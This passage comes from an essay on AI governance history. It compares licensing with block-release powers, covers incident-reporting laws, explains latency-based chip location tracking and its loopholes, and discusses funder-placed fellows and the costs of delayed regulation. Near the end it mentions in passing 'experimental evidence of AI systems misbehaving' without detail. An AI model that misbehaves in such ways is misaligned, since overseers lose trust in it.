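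Governments adopted weaker versions of licensing. Biden's order required developers to report large training runs, and New York will require large developers to register. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these are companies that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Muehlhauser wanted licences so that governments would know who was building such models and have control over them, but registration provides only the information.

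The proposal closest to a licence is a Senate draft reported in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to stop the release of an unsafe model. The draft would also override state AI laws.

If officials don't act, a licensing law keeps a new model from being released, while a power to block lets the company release it. If developers finish 40 new frontier models in a year and an agency has enough staff to examine ten, the other 30 must wait under a licensing law but can be released unexamined under a blocking law. The blocking law does less damage if the agency is slow or incompetent, but gives less protection if one of the 30 is dangerous. Which is better depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm a delay does,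 and specialists still disagree about both.

### Incident reports

Accident reporting, an idea also in Brundage's 2020 report, has had the most success. Muehlhauser's model was aviation, where regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. He thought many reports could stay confidential, so that regulators would learn where the dangers were without exposing every company to bad publicity.

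California's law has required reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026. New York will allow 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. The EU also requires reports of serious incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting duty. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill with similar rules, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

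Incident reporting passed more easily than licensing partly because it requires little of a company when nothing goes wrong and is easy to change. The state offices that receive the reports can fine a company for breaking the disclosure rules, but have much less power over the model that caused the incident. If the first accident is also the worst, even a good reporting law will only require the company to report it within three days.

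### Tracking chips

Muehlhauser wanted the government to know where the most advanced chips were, because a company could evade other rules by training models on undeclared hardware. Biden's order took a small step toward this by requiring reports on very large clusters. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, goes further for exported chips.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chip itself. The last of these can work by timing. A trusted server sends a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer after 6 milliseconds. The message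 took at most 3 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within:

3 × 200 = 600 kilometres

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the answer arrive sooner. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, though a slow answer may only mean a poor connection.

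The industry disputes whether this would work in practice. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. His account is useful evidence, but he wants the bill to pass. In November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips were, which suggests that at least some checks are practical.

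The draft has weaknesses a company could exploit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets inspections alone satisfy the requirement, and that these inspections must be periodic but need not be unannounced. A dishonest owner who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on any. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require the first security mechanisms.

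The bill is still pending. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Support grew in November after a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 3 December, one advocate gave odds as high as 65 per cent that Congress would pass at least a couple of the pending chip measures, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

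As with the export controls of 2022, legislators are acting mainly because of China, not because they fear losing control of AI. Tracking would also do nothing about chips the government allows China to buy. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

### What people already in government contributed

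If the advice to build a career and wait was right, well-placed people should have been ready when politicians wanted help. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the best test of this. When he signed it, Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, was the White House's special adviser on AI. His role was public, and it was the sort of position career advisers had hoped someone would reach.

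RAND's part is less certain. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, was running RAND by then, and RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. This is good evidence that an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy contributed to the text, but not that Open Philanthropy asked for any particular clause or that any clause would have been missing without RAND.

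The evidence on junior fellows is weaker. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for legislators or committees that were preparing AI bills. It is reasonable but speculative to infer that these fellows shaped the bills, since congressional offices have other staff and hear from many lobbyists. Better evidence would be a draft written by a fellow, or a legislator's account of what the fellow had changed. Berger and Oehlsen include fellowships among the work they value, but don't describe what any fellow achieved in the post.

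Critics told *Politico* that the network drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination, and that licences would protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies, and Muehlhauser disclosed in his April post that he sat on Anthropic's board, without shares or pay. The objection about smaller rivals has some force against a licensing rule that only rich companies can afford to obey, but less against rules that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, because those rules exempt smaller firms.

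It is also a problem for an interest group to pay for public officials' staff, whatever the staff work on, because a senator's constituents can't easily tell whose views an adviser brings to the job. Outside fellowships are common in Congress, and scientific societies have paid for them for decades, but the practice is easier to defend when many funders with different aims take part.

Outside influence is easier to document for the state bills. California lets organisations sponsor a bill openly, and SB 1047's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The career advice of 2019 to 2023 had directed recruits mainly to Washington, yet the laws now in force or about to take effect came from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. The main federal achievement of the people placed in Washington lasted less than 15 months, because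 a new president could revoke it without Congress.

### What delay cost and what it avoided

Before ChatGPT, few legislators would have voted for a law on frontier models, so a draft finished in 2021 would probably have gone unused. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and Wiener introduced SB 1047 a little over 14 months later. If a good draft had been ready, he or someone else could have introduced it almost at once. The lack of drafts therefore explains at most about 14 months of the delay in California. Passing SB 1047, losing it to a veto and starting again took another 23 months, until SB 53 took effect.

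Fourteen months may have mattered more in Washington, where senators from both parties were looking for proposals during 2023 and opposition was still disorganised. Berger and Oehlsen note that AI's growing economic importance has since created a new, well-financed opposition to many safety efforts. If Congress had passed even a modest reporting law in 2023, a president could not have revoked it alone. But Congress often fails to act on subjects with plenty of finished bills, so the shortage of proposals should not take most of the blame for its inaction.

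Muehlhauser's change of mind about subsidies is the best-documented case in which waiting may have avoided a mistake. If Open Philanthropy had campaigned for American chip factories and AI research funding in early 2022, it would have spent money on goals that he considered harmful a year later. But he admitted that more analysis might reverse his opinion again, and Congress passed the chip subsidies anyway. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that democracies should keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. That goal is compatible with opposing subsidies and favouring export controls, for example, but the funder's view of the competition was evidently still developing.

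An early law could also have set its threshold badly. GPT-3, the best-known large model of 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Suppose legislators that year had aimed at much larger systems and set the limit ten times higher, at 3.1 × 10²⁴. The Future of Life Institute cited an estimate that GPT-4 used 7,000 per cent more computation than GPT-3, or 71 times as much:

71 × 3.1 × 10²³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵

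Within three years, a leading model would have been seven times over the limit, and many ordinary models would be over it by now. Today's usual limit of 10²⁶ operations is only about 4.5 times the computation used to train GPT-4, so it will become outdated too. Having a way to update the limit helps more than waiting for the right number. SB 53, for example, has a state agency recommend changes to the law's definitions each year.

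EU legislators didn't wait, and their 2021 draft was poorly suited to the technology that mattered most two years later, as Flynn would have feared. But because the bill was already moving through the institutions, they could add a chapter on general-purpose models. As a result, binding duties applied in Europe five months before California's law took effect.

Karnofsky's worry about lasting mistakes should count more for some kinds of rules than for others. Biden's order did not last, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions in order to keep American technology from China's military. Foreign manufacturers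 responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. Congress did not let the president relax the rule until 2013.

He fears that the chip bills will repeat the mistake. The comparison fits bans on sales better than tracking, because tracking leaves a lawful customer free to buy. Some customers might still prefer a chip that doesn't report its location, though. The comparison also suggests that the case for waiting is strongest for statutes that push foreign companies to build their own supply chain, since these can do damage that repeal won't undo. A duty to publish a safety framework has no comparable effect.

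Some researchers still defend a form of restraint. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up their capacity to respond. They also claim, as much of the advice of 2017 did not, that some policies are worth adopting now because they would reduce risk without slowing innovation much.

Berger and Oehlsen, writing for the funder, give a sympathetic account of its early years. They present the early grants as a response to the uncertainty that Muehlhauser described in 2020, and attribute the later change to faster AI progress, wider agreement about the worst risks, new experimental evidence of AI systems misbehaving, and growing rivalry between governments. They don't claim that anyone answered his questions about regulation and the speed of progress. Nor do they ask whether some of the early money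 should have gone to drafting laws, which would have been a useful test of their approach. They now describe that approach as trying different ways of improving the outcome and adapting to what they learn, which is much the same as what Flynn's critics urged on him in 2017.
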